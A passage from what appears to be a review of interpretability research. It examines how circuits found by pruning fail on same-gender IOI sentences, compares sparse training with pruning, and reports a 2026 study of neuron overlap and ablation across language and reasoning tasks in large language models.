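The circuits' behavior on new sentences was more worrying. The search for the simplified IOI task used only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can solve these using either person's gender, since one determines the other. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. They had relied on the wrong person, which the full model evidently doesn't do. In other cases, a node distinguished questions from statements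 in the circuit but not in the full model.

These failures concern the search, not sparse training itself. The replication also set ablated nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean values, so its problems may be worse than theirs. Zhang adopted several precautions in response, including the LayerNorm clamp. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of sparse and dense language models with all of these precautions, so the factor of 16 is uncertain. That factor also describes the size of single circuits, and small circuits for different tasks can still share most of their nodes.

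Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparse weights, while pruning only removes weights from one that is already organised. This would explain why the two methods gave such different results, but the networks also differed in kind, size and task. Training a vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would be a fairer test. But Zhang also cites a result in which rewriting an already trained language model's weights as products of sparse matrices gave smaller circuits. That method creates new units, whereas pruning keeps the old ones, so the choice of units may matter as much as when the weights are made sparse.

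### Shared neurons across language tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest recent claim of functional modularity. It compares 46 tasks in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which use different networks in the human brain.

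Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For every neuron, Han and colleagues multiplied the difference in its output between the two prompts by the gradient of the answer, then kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The average Jaccard similarity between two tasks was 12.9% in the same domain and 3.0% in different domains. For sets of equal size, this means two tasks shared about 23% of their top neurons within a domain and 6% across domains.

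A permutation test checked whether the domains matter. It left the overlaps unchanged, reassigned the domain labels to tasks at random 10,000 times, and recalculated the difference between the two averages each time. None of the random assignments produced a difference as large as the real one. A clustering algorithm that didn't use the labels also recovered groups close to the four domains.

The permutation test shows that the grouping isn't accidental, but it doesn't identify the cause. One possible cause is wording, which is often similar within a domain. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template, for example, and nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic or equations. Han and colleagues measured how similar the prompts were and found that this didn't fully account for the overlap. They also tested GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks, and found only a division between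 language and everything else. This makes shared vocabulary a less likely explanation, although GPT-2 is so much smaller that it may also represent the wording less well.

Ablation supports the division too. While the model performed one task, Han and colleagues gave the top neurons of another task the values they would have on the altered prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. These replacement values push the model towards the wrong answer, so the test is harsher than deleting information. In the one model where they also tried mean ablation, accuracy fell by only 2 to 8 points within domains, but this was still more than across domains.

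The separation is also strongest among the most influential neurons. With the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains. With the top 5%, the ratio was only 1.4, and two tasks from different domains had a similarity of 10.2%, about four times chance. Since nobody tested whether any of these sets is sufficient for its task, they are not circuits in the sense used for image classes. A sufficient circuit might have to include many less specialized neurons and so overlap more.

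Even the separate neurons probably don't work in isolation. The top reasoning neurons are mostly in the middle and later layers, while the top language neurons also appear in the early layers. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the language neurons process the text first and pass the result to the reasoning neurons.
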